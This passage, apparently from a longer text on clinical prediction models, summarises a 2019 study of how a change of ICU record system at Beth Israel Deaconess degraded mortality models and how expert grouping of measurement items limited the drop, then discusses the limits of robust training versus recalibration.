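In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Heart rate was item 211 in the old system and item 220045 in the new one. A model that read heart rate from item 211 would get no values from the new system, although nurses were still measuring it.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied the effect in 21,877 intensive care stays. Clinical experts sorted 181 laboratory tests and vital signs into 68 groups, each for one underlying concept. For example, they put the old and new heart rate items in one group and the different blood sugar measurements in another. They then converted each group to common units and averaged its values.

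The table gives the largest drop in AUROC for predicting death, compared with the first test year. All the models were refitted every year on all earlier data. The LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process a patient's measurements hour by hour.

| Model | Original items | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
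| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For long stays, grouping items reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Yearly refitting on the original items could not prevent the collapse, because the earlier records contained hardly any examples of the new items. Most models did not recover quickly, and the GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data.

Automatic methods did worse than manual grouping by experts. Compressing the items into 68 statistical components was worse than leaving them unchanged. Software that grouped items by their written descriptions helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. A follow-up paper, *Feature Restricted Group Dropout for Robust Electronic Health Record Predictions* (Nestor et al., 2022), tried to get the same protection from the design of the network, without manual grouping.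 This design helped against certain disturbances, but an ordinary LSTM was still the best model in nearly half the cases.

The experts succeeded because they knew exactly what had changed and what hadn't. Their groups would not have helped with a new treatment, and another hospital would need its own groups. The 2022 study by Guo and colleagues used only records from the newer system, so it didn't test models across the change of system. The two studies therefore show that a precise assumption can be very effective when it's true, but not that grouping is better than invariant training in general.

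### Assumptions made in advance

Robust training requires developers to make assumptions about a shift during training, before it happens. They must decide which environments to compare, what should stay the same across them and how much the future may differ from the past. A team that updates a model can look at recent outcomes before making its assumptions.

No training method can guarantee that predicted risks will stay accurate. For example, if surgery becomes safer next year, a model that hasn't been updated will still predict the same risks for the same kinds of patient, unless one of its inputs reflects the improvement.

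The ranking of patients is easier to preserve than the accuracy of their predicted risks, because the ranking stays the same when everyone's odds fall by the same factor. This fits the results for ADAPT and the Stanford models, whose demonstrated benefits are in discrimination. Recalibration can't restore discrimination. A hospital could therefore use robust training to refit less often, but it would still need recent outcomes to keep the predicted risks accurate.
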